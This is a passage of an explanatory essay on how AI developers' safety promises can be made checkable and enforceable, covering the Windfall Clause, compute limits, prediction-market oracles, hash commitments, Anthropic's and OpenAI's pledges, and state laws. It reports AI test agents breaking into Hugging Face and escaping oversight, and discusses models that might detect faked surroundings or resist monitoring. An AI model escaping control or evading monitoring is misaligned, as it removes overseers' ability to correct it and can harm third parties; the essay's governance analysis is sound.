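**Audited profits.** *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposed that AI companies bind themselves to donate part of their profits if those profits ever became historically enormous. In the paper's illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing on annual profits up to 0.1 percent of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. It owes 1 percent of profits between that level and 1 percent of world product, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent of world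 product, and half of anything above that. If world product were $100 trillion, a company that earned $2 trillion would owe $209 billion, about a tenth of its profits. Apple's 2018 profits were about 0.06 percent of world product, so it would have owed nothing.

The condition does well on the first three tests. The parties set the brackets at signing, and because these are shares of world product, they keep their meaning as the economy grows. The contract uses the world product figure from a body it names, such as the World Bank, so the parties don't have to settle economists' disputes about the true size of the world economy. The profit figure comes from the company's own financial statements, but outside auditors check them, and a company that falsifies its accounts risks much more than its deposit. Investors already rely on conditions like this. Hart cites Kaplan and Strömberg's finding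 that venture capital contracts often shift voting or board control when a company's earnings or net worth fall below a set level.

Purpose is the weak point, because a company might move its profits out of reach. O'Keefe and colleagues consider three ways to do it.

- The company could assign the profits to a subsidiary. The clause can prevent this by binding the parent company and counting the whole group's profits.
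- It could pay the profits out as dividends before meeting its obligation. If the clause is legally binding, this would be unlawful, because a company can pay dividends only from what remains after its liabilities.
- It could sell its AI assets to a company that hasn't signed. The sale price would count as profit, so the seller would have no reason to accept less than the assets were worth to it.

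O'Keefe and colleagues expect that other loopholes remain. They also wanted the total owed to rise smoothly, because a sudden jump gives a company a strong motive to stay just below it. Suppose a company owed 10 percent of all its profits once they passed $1 trillion. It would keep $945 billion if it earned $1.05 trillion, but almost $1 trillion if it earned slightly less than the threshold, so it might waste money to hold its profits down. An all-or-nothing deposit has the same flaw. If the condition is a number, the parties can reduce the problem by making the amount forfeited grow with the size of the breach.

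**Training compute** is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. The parties can write down a limit, say 10²⁶ operations, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether the developer had kept to it. Suppose delivery records and electricity use show that the developer ran 100,000 chips for 30 days, and that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and the logs that show how much belong to the developer. If the chips ran at 30 percent of capacity, the total was about 0.8 × 10²⁶, which is within the limit, but at 45 percent it was about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over it.

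The parties also need rules about which compute to count. Without them, a developer could leave out failed runs or the compute used to generate training data with another model. Even an accurate count is only a proxy for danger. Better training methods let a developer build a more capable model with the same compute, so a limit that was low enough to prevent dangerous models when the parties signed may be too high two years later.

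**Adequate safeguards.** One way to make "adequate" decidable is to replace it with a list of required safeguards, such as filtering certain requests and encrypting the model's files. But the list may leave out something important, as the coal contract left out ash. Hart gives private prisons as another example. Governments' contracts with prison companies cover food, hygiene, health care, education and more, but he and two colleagues argued that the contracts were seriously incomplete on the use of force and the quality of staff. A company could therefore comply with its contract and still save money by hiring cheap, unqualified guards. Similarly, a developer could build every safeguard on its list but assign too few people to run them.

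The other way is to keep the word and agree on who will interpret it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes software that holds money in escrow and releases it when an AI agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that it has finished the agreed work. Some clauses need a judgement that no formula can supply, such as whether a hotel suits a family. For these, the parties appoint an "expert" when they sign, such as a particular AI model with a particular prompt, and accept its verdict as the truth. In one example, the agent may book only hotels that the expert rates at least 7 out of 10. The software records each rating, so the agent can't get a better one by asking again about the same evidence.

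An expert of this kind could also rule on safeguards, which would give the adjudicator a yes or no. But the expert would see only the evidence it was given, most of which would come from the developer. If the expert were a fixed model with a known prompt, the developer could also practise on a copy until it found a presentation that passed. A human panel would be harder to rehearse against but less predictable, which raises the chance of wrongful forfeiture. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge that enforcement can't repair an agreement with the wrong terms.

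A promise of "low risk" can remain hard to check even when it includes a number. Suppose a developer promises that its model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, but the true chance is 1 in 100. The year will still pass without a catastrophe 99 percent of the time, compared with more than 99.99 percent if the developer was right. A year without a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence for the promise, since it raises the odds in the developer's favour by only about 1 percent.

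An adjudicator would instead have to examine the estimate, which rests on the developer's own tests and on assumptions that competent people dispute. The parties could write the condition as "the developer's published estimate is below 1 in 10,000", which anyone could check, but then the developer would decide whether it keeps its own deposit. They would probably do better to drop the word "risk" and name a test, a passing score and an outsider to run it, though a model could pass and still be dangerous.

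### Telling a program what happened

A deposit locked in a smart contract still depends on a person or service, called an oracle, to report what happened. The oracle problem is that the contract pays out even if the report is false, so users must trust the oracle instead of an escrow agent.

Polymarket uses an oracle called UMA for many of its bets. ChainSecurity's *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit* describes the process for sports. Anyone can propose a result by putting up a bond. If nobody objects within a set period, the result stands, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. Anyone who objects must also put up a bond, and holders of UMA's digital tokens then vote on the answer. In the case covered by CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces major credibility crisis after whales forced a "YES" UFO vote*, the objection period was two hours, the vote typically took about two days, and bonds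 were commonly near $750. This process is cheap and quick when the answer is obvious, but a $750 bond would be trivial to a developer with $60 million at stake.

A dispute in 2026 shows how the process can go wrong even when everyone agrees on the facts. Polymarket users bet on whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. According to *Did Polymarket Get It Wrong?*, the company sold 32 bitcoin for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. It disclosed the sale to the US securities regulator on 1 June, a day after the market closed. Polymarket later said in a note that confirmation after the deadline didn't count, and the bet settled as "No". Two traders who had bet "Yes" sued in July. According to The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision*, they say in their complaint that the market had designated the company's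 regulatory filing as its source.

Although this condition had a date, a yes-or-no question and an official source, the traders read the deadline as applying only to the sale, while Polymarket applied it to the confirmation as well. A more honest oracle wouldn't have helped, because honest people could read the rule either way. The remedy is to write two dates into the condition, one for the event and a later one for the evidence. For example, a developer might pledge not to release a model before 1 March and allow anyone to submit proof of an early release until 1 September.

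Voters may also have a stake in the answer. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) describes a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain records, which found that the anonymous token holders who ruled on contested bets had often placed bets on them. An AI developer's rivals or investors could likewise buy tokens and vote on a pledge in which they have a stake, so token holders would be poor adjudicators of a pledge with a large deposit.

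### Fixing a document without revealing it

Sometimes a developer can't publish a condition or evidence immediately. A test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, for example, might contain dangerous details, or the developer might prepare its model for the test if outsiders published the questions. Cryptographic commitment lets someone fix a document's contents now and reveal them later. The usual tool is a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different string. With a sound hash function, nobody can feasibly find two files that give the same string, or work backwards from the string to the file.

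A developer that wanted to commit to its test results would proceed as follows.

1. It writes the document and adds a long random number. Without the number, an outsider could guess a short document. If the whole text were either "passed" or "failed", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.
2. It runs the document and the number through the hash function.
3. It publishes the resulting string, called the hash, somewhere that records the date and that it can't alter, such as a public blockchain or a printed newspaper.
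4. Later, it releases the document and the random number.
5. Anyone can run them through the same function. If the result matches the published hash, the document is the one that the developer committed to.

Polymarket settles disputed bets with a procedure of this type. UMA's voters commit to their votes before revealing them, which keeps them from copying one another.

A match shows that the text hasn't changed since the developer published the hash. This helps with the first of the four tests, because a developer can't quietly lower a secret passing score after seeing the results. But a false result can be hashed too, so a match doesn't show that the document is accurate. It also doesn't show that the document is complete, since the developer could have run twenty tests and reported only the twelve that went well. To show that a result came from a particular model, the developer would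 need other techniques, such as proofs about how a computation ran.

The developer may also have committed to more than one version. On the same day, it could publish the hash of a document that sets the passing score at 50 and the hash of another that sets it at 80, under different names if necessary. After seeing the results, it could reveal only the version that suits it, and someone who sees one matching document can't tell that another exists. To prevent this, the parties can agree in advance to use one register, which accepts a single hash from the developer for each question, and to ignore anything published elsewhere. The developer might still refuse to reveal a document that turned out to be embarrassing. A deposit can be made conditional on revealing it, because "the developer reveals the matching document by 1 June" is almost as easy to check as the publication of a report.

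### A promisee that cannot look for itself

All these methods assume that the promisee can read a filing or check a hash for itself, which may not be true of an AI system. Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, considers deals in which people would reward AI systems whose aims may differ from their developer's, in exchange for safe and useful work. Mikhail Samin replied that an AI would find it hard to verify that the developer had really signed the contract and wasn't faking the AI's surroundings. A developer that controls everything a model reads could forge both the contract and the escrow agent's confirmation. Nardo agreed that this was a big problem and had no clever solution, but thought that a model with free access to the internet and video calls would be harder to fool than one that saw only filtered text. David Manheim pointed out that such a model would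 also be harder for humans to monitor. Others suggested a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, or an escrow agent to hold the money so that the people who promised it wouldn't be tempted to keep it. Either would make it harder for the developer to take the money back, but the AI would still need some reason to think that the trustees or the agent existed. Nardo has come to expect that most of the credibility will come from particular people's tendency to keep their promises rather than from legal or cryptographic mechanisms.

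## What developers have promised and how far they have kept it

Most safety promises by AI developers have no deposit behind them and no adjudicator to rule on them. Anyone checking whether a company kept its word has to piece together an answer from what the company publishes, what its staff say and what reporters learn.

### The White House commitments

The most thorough check of developers' promises so far covers eight voluntary commitments to the US government. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed them in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to have testers try to make their models misbehave, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. (Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who stole them could run the model.) The White House set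 no penalty for breaking these promises and no procedure for checking them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. A company scored 1 if the documents showed it had done what the indicator described, and 0 if they didn't.

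The average score was 54 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple scored lowest, at 13.3 percent. The weakest area was the security of model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish such information, so a company could keep any of the others fully and still score zero on it. This matters most for weight security, because a detailed description of a company's defences can help an attacker. The 17 percent average is therefore compatible with almost any level of security. Wang and colleagues concede this but note that at least one company had published evidence for each of the three security indicators. Anthropic, for instance, had disclosed that it runs an insider risk programme, which is of little use to an attacker. Other companies with such programmes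 could probably have disclosed as much.

High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but half of them received full marks because they made no models that produce either. Meta received the point for child protection because it works with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

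Some of the wording was so loose that the scorers disagreed. For example, one commitment was to "empowering trust and safety teams", with no indication of how much power would be enough. The two scorers initially agreed in 363 of 480 cases (75.6 percent) and settled the rest by discussion with their co-authors.

That figure roughly indicates how accurately an adjudicator would judge pledges like these. If the scorers erred independently, and equally often in both directions, their rate of disagreement implies that each was wrong about 14 percent of the time. In the earlier example of a developer that would gain $2 billion from an early release, setting p at 0.86 and q at 0.14 would raise the cost of posting a sufficient deposit from about $270 million to about $680 million. A real adjudicator could discuss hard cases with colleagues, as the researchers did, but would also face lawyers for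 a company with a great deal to lose.

It is also unclear how much the commitments changed what companies do. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored an average of 69 percent, and those that signed in September averaged 44.6 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better, and a company can easily promise what it already does. They recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, and suggest that companies report after six months on what they did to fulfil each one.

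### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a more specific promise in the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023). The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous pathogens. Anthropic's models were then at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded on half of a listed set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy itself and operate without human help.

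Each level came with required safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would secure the weights well enough that criminals and most other non-state attackers probably could not steal them. It would release the model only if leading experts had tried and failed to get help from it in causing a catastrophe. If its models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company wrote, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and said it expected the main ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints".

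The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body set up by Anthropic that appoints some of the company's directors. In its launch announcement, Anthropic called the commitments its "current best guess" and predicted that it would revise them rapidly. In the policy itself, though, it expected most changes to be incremental, such as adding a new level or adjusting a test. It could imagine loosening the policy substantially in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state were developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

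Anthropic has since revised the policy at least eight times. The table lists the changes that matter most here.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind, with fixed tests and testing intervals |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced the fixed tests with a written case that a model is far enough below each threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped its promise to define tests for the next level before reaching the current one |
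| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Withdrew the unilateral pledge to pause and introduced public goals and regular risk reports |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Stopped guaranteeing all regular staff fully unredacted risk reports, and promised to disclose redactions in the public version |

The pledge became harder to check well before Anthropic withdrew it. Under version 1.0, someone with access to the results could have seen whether a model passed half of the listed tasks. Version 2.0 replaced that numerical threshold with a judgment about whether Anthropic had made a convincing argument, and under version 2.2 Anthropic left that judgment to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Anthropic gave practical reasons for the change, explaining that fixed tests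 might miss new risks or react too early, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

The first version was precise enough for Anthropic to catch itself breaking it. In October 2024, Anthropic listed four ways in which it had fallen short, or arguably fallen short, of the policy's letter:

- It had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
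- It had changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- It had not designed its tests in one area to establish the safety margin it had promised.

Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the testing interval to six months and dropped the numerical margin. Outsiders know about the lapses only because Anthropic published them. An all-or-nothing deposit would suit such a policy badly, because Anthropic could have lost the whole sum for testing three days late, even though it says it used those days to improve the tests.

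In version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic still promised to pause training if a new model was at least as capable as one that required ASL-3 security and that security wasn't in place. But it now said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

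Version 3.0 replaced the pledge itself. Anthropic now separated what it planned to do regardless of others from what it thought the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. It wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It still promised to delay development or release in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors' actions. Otherwise, it offered a roadmap of safety goals and a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and said it would publicly grade its own progress on the goals. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) described the goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared".

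The announcement gave three reasons. The first was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't establish that it was high either. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The second reason was a political climate hostile to regulation. The third was that one developer might be unable to meet, on its own, the requirements for more capable models. The think tank RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

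Some of the new goals are easy to check. By April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on data retention. These are much smaller promises than a pledge to stop training, and the company deliberately chose goals it thought it could achieve.

The power to amend Anthropic's policy has changed very little. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the trust. The company must publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so it could announce a change and act on it the same day. The trust has gained some powers, including approval of outside reviewers. It must also approve any risk report in which a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose much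 of the risk anyway. But the board can remove that rule without the trust's approval, as long as it consults the trust first.

### Was the pledge broken or changed?

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments and later joined Anthropic, argued for the new version. He says the policy was always open to revision, and that he expected a completely new kind of policy to change dramatically. He thinks companies know too little to make rigid commitments wisely, and that a bad commitment can force a company into a costly step that nobody thinks is sensible. He also believes the old thresholds made it harder for staff to assess risks candidly.

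Karnofsky also argues that a lone pause may not reduce risk. Some rivals would treat it as an opportunity, and the company that paused could lose its influence and its ability to study the most capable models. He can imagine circumstances in which Anthropic should pause alone, but he doubts he could define them well enough in advance to commit to pausing.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gives the critics' case in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He objects that people relied on Anthropic's promise and that breaking it makes future trust and coordination harder. Even if withdrawing the pledge was right, he argues, the company should face consequences for having made it. He does not argue that Anthropic should pause merely because it once said it would, and he credits the company with announcing the change openly instead of waiting until the pledge constrained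 it.

The texts support Karnofsky on procedure. Anthropic's board could amend the policy from the first day, and the company announced the change openly. It also maintained that it had the safeguards its existing models required, so by its own account it was not withdrawing a pledge whose conditions had been met. Outsiders would have struggled to check this. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had decided that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross a threshold for automating AI research that would have triggered further requirements. It added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming difficult and involved more subjective judgement than it would like.

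Version 3.0 is harder to explain as an ordinary revision. Anthropic had told readers to expect mostly incremental changes, but this version removed the central promise. The change also didn't fit the exception for competition in version 2.2, which applied once a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic withdrew the pledge because it expected a situation in which it paused while less careful developers carried on, but it wrote in version 3.0 that "this situation has not yet arisen".

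The argument against pausing alone may well be right, but it was already available in 2023. Karnofsky's primer, published in 2024, suggested an escape clause for this case. The closest thing in the first version of Anthropic's policy was a clause for extreme emergencies, and Anthropic rejected similar reasoning in a footnote. When judging how dangerous its models were, it would not discount risks that other companies' models already posed, because doing so could start a "race to the bottom". The argument is therefore a good reason not to make an unconditional pledge, but a weaker answer to people who believed the pledge.

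Mowshowitz's evidence on how many people relied on the policy is mostly testimony. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and pointed to the pledge in bold type. Hubinger has since said he meant only that the policy set out clear lines, not that the company would never move them.

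Karnofsky says he has seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans as a result. But some of the strongest evidence comes from Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0 of the policy. He told critics that much of the original text and many employees' statements had presented the commitments as far more ironclad than the new version does. He called this poor judgement, and accepted that the policy had played some role in recruiting people worried about AI risk.

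Thomas also said that staff could see early discussion of something like version 3.0 from January 2025, although he doubted that the company decided on it at a single moment. After that date, Anthropic published versions 2.1 and 2.2, which still included a pledge to pause. For about a year, employees had a better idea than the public of how long the pledge might last. Anyone who relies on a revisable promise faces this problem, because whoever made the promise is usually the first to know they may want to revise it.

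Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic now has no commitments, only statements of intent. This seems right as a description of what outsiders can enforce, but it was just as true in 2023. He reports that some outsiders now regard AI companies' safety commitments in general as worthless.

A deposit alone would not have solved this. Suppose Anthropic had put $1 billion in escrow in 2023, to be forfeited if it failed to follow its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The board could have removed the pledge in February 2026, trained a model in March that the pledge would have prohibited, and recovered the deposit, because the company would have followed the policy in force at each point. The escrow agreement would have to refer to one fixed text, such as version 1.0, published on 19 September 2023, and require the promisee's consent to any change. The company could still improve its policy, but it could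 not release itself from the original promise.

### OpenAI's computing pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team that would work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the effort 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. In May 2024, Fortune reported that the team had never come close to receiving that share, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. It cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had resigned days earlier and written that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. OpenAI disbanded the team that month.

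OpenAI's pledge has a number and a time limit, but an adjudicator would still have trouble deciding whether it was kept. Suppose OpenAI had 100,000 chips when it made the promise. It could have meant 20,000 chips for the full four years, or a fifth of one year's capacity spread over four, which averages 5,000. It could also have meant to provide most of the computing power near the end, and so argue that the promise isn't due until July 2027. It is also unclear whether safety research by other teams would count. Even if these questions were settled, the evidence would be in OpenAI's own usage logs. A checkable version would set a minimum number of chip-hours for each quarter, define which work counts, and let an auditor read the logs.

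### Two disputes over safety frameworks

In February 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a draft safety framework and said it planned to release a revised version within three months. In May, The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks whether AI companies follow their published policies, pointed out that the deadline had passed. TechCrunch found no acknowledgement of this on xAI's official channels. xAI published a new framework in August. Anyone could check this promise by looking at xAI's website, but meeting the deadline would not have shown whether the framework was any good.

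A dispute with OpenAI in February 2026 was much less clear. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI treated as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards to prevent such a model from acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement to apply only when a model could also work autonomously over long periods. It told Fortune it was confident it had complied with the law. As with the bet on Strategy's bitcoin, the two sides disagreed about what the wording required, but here OpenAI was interpreting wording it had written itself.

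### Broken, amended, vague or unverifiable

| Promise | Status | Why |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's revised framework within three months | Broken | The date passed without a new version |
| Anthropic's tests every three months | Broken | The company reported that it was three days late |
| Anthropic's unilateral pledge to pause | Amended | The board withdrew it under the policy's own procedure |
| White House commitment to empower safety teams | Too vague to judge | Nobody defined how much power is enough |
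| OpenAI's safeguards for high-risk coding models | Too vague to judge | The company and its critics read the requirement differently |
| White House commitment to protect model weights | Unverifiable | Companies can comply without publishing evidence |
| OpenAI's 20 percent of computing power | Unverifiable | Reporting points to a breach, but OpenAI holds the records and the terms are loose |

The two promises that companies most clearly broke are among the least important in the table. This is probably because a promise has to be precise before anyone can show that a company broke it, and companies have been most precise about small things such as dates. A simple count of broken promises would therefore favour developers that promise vaguely or disclose little. For example, it would penalise Anthropic for its three-day delay, but not a company that had never set a testing interval.

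## How legal penalties can stand behind a voluntary pledge

A company's published promise can become enforceable even if the company never puts up a deposit. Legislators can require the company to follow its own safety framework, and regulators or investors can sue if it misrepresents its safety practices. The company can also make the promise directly to a public authority. A fine or damages award then replaces the deposit, and a court usually adjudicates.

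### Laws that require developers to follow their own frameworks

California's *SB 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It defines these developers as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident such as a biological attack. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks or about whether they are following their frameworks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

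The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, follow the same model. The EU's AI Act instead requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, whatever they have promised. Developers can sign a voluntary code of practice, which calls for a safety framework, and use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all signed.

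| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a framework, follow it and don't mislead people about it | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same, but the framework must go into detail | State attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 1 January 2027 |
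| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | State attorney general | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Registration from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| AI Act (EU) | Assess and reduce large-scale risks | European Commission | 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026 |

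In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, even when a customer relied on the framework. The chance of a penalty therefore depends on what that official finds out and chooses to pursue. The California and Illinois laws make a penalty more likely by protecting safety staff who report violations.

A bigger weakness is that the developer can change the framework without anyone's permission, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Anthropic's pledge to pause had been part of a framework under SB 53, the company could still have withdrawn it lawfully. The wording even seems to let a developer change its framework, act on the new version, and explain the change a few weeks later.

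### False statements to the public and to investors

Older laws against deception cover promises that never appear in a framework. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight, but that it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and failed to follow its own internal policies.

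The caption of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public-nuisance statute, not SB 53. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, the surrender of any resulting profits, and court orders to stop the alleged practices. He also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), Boone quotes a spokesperson as saying that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI lab has identified. If Bonta wins on the deception claim, the case will show that a general assurance about safety can be enforced, and other companies might respond by giving fewer assurances.

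Investors can sue over false statements too. In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement that a US company submits to the Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the statement was false or misleading about something a reasonable investor would consider important. They generally don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Suppose a company stated in its S-1 that it tested every model for biological risks before release, but had skipped two. If the shares fell when this came out, buyers could claim the loss, up to the original offering price.

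Companies limit this liability by warning investors about what could go wrong. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing. Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company also told investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". An investor who had read these warnings would struggle to argue that Anthropic had promised safety.

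Courts also tend to protect forecasts and plans that come with specific warnings. Congress wrote a similar protection into statute, but it excludes initial public offerings, so a company going public must rely on the judge-made version. A warning gives much less protection if the company says something might happen when it knows it already has. In 2021, a federal appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, on roughly this ground, after the company had kept quiet about a software bug that exposed users' data.

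The S-1 therefore adds some legal force to Anthropic's statements about what it already does, but very little to any expectation that it will pause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators inside the company but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Because Anthropic told investors it would keep going, they can't complain later that it did.

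Securities law also compensates only investors, and only for losses on their shares. If a developer broke a safety pledge and its share price went up, shareholders would have nothing to claim. Someone harmed by the model would have to sue under a different law.

### Agreements with a public authority

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When it wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose alongside profit, it negotiated with the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based. In October 2025, Delaware issued a statement of no objection and California signed a memorandum of understanding. The main safety terms were these:

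- The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
- On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the company's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release.
- The committee's chair can observe the company's board meetings but doesn't sit on its board.

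The two attorneys general can enforce these terms, but customers and the general public can't. Delaware law lets shareholders sue over a public benefit corporation's duty to balance profit against its public purpose, but only if together they hold at least 2 percent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

The agreements are harder to escape than a framework, since OpenAI shouldn't be able to rewrite them without involving the officials it made them with. However, they mostly determine who may stop a release, rather than when the committee must stop one. If the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model, an attorney general would have no passing score or deadline to cite.

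The EU's AI Act has a more flexible version of this. If the Commission is concerned about a model, the developer can offer specific measures to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make the offer binding. The developer could then face a fine for breaking a promise it drafted itself.

Regulators have punished companies for breaking agreements like these. In 2012, Facebook accepted an order from the US Federal Trade Commission to settle charges that it had deceived users about privacy. In 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion over allegations that it had violated the order. The penalty was about 9 percent of its 2018 revenue, but its shares rose on the day the press reported the settlement, so investors had probably expected a worse outcome.

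### Are the penalties large enough?

The deposit inequality also applies to fines, with the fine F in place of the deposit: (p − q)F ≥ G. A fine is cheaper than a deposit for an honest developer because it doesn't tie up any money. In the $2 billion example, where p was 90 percent and q was 2 percent, a sufficient deposit cost about $270 million to post. A $2.27 billion fine, the same size as that deposit, would have an expected cost of $45 million for an honest developer, from the 2 percent chance of being fined wrongly.

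The state fines are far smaller. At the same probabilities, a $1 million fine deters only breaches worth less than $880,000. California would have to prove more than 2,200 separate violations to deter the $2 billion breach. New York's penalties were originally $10 million and $30 million, but an amendment cut them to a tenth of that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Even $30 million would not have deterred the developer in the first example, which stood to lose $40 million by delaying. For comparison, Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash on hand at $131 billion.

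The EU's maximum fine is much higher. A developer with annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, which would easily deter the $40 million breach but not the $2 billion one. The maximum would reach $2.27 billion only at a turnover of about $76 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or order its withdrawal, which would reduce the gain from releasing it.

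Bonta's $2,500 per violation may also add up to a serious threat, because a court can count many violations. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. At $2,500 each, about 909,000 violations would reach $2.27 billion, and ChatGPT has far more users than that. How a court would count violations in the OpenAI case is uncertain.

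The surrender of profits could matter even more. If a developer that is caught must give up its whole gain and pay a fine on top, the condition becomes

(p − q)F ≥ (1 − p)G.

With the same numbers, the fine then needs to be only about $227 million, a tenth of the earlier figure. But the gain is hard to work out, because an early release might win customers who stay for years, and the court would have to decide how much of the revenue from them was due to the breach.

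Legal penalties aren't the only deterrent, since a developer found to have broken the law may also lose staff and government contracts. But a maximum penalty of $1 million is small enough to raise the day-care problem, because a company might come to treat it as the price of breaking its framework.

### Losses larger than the company

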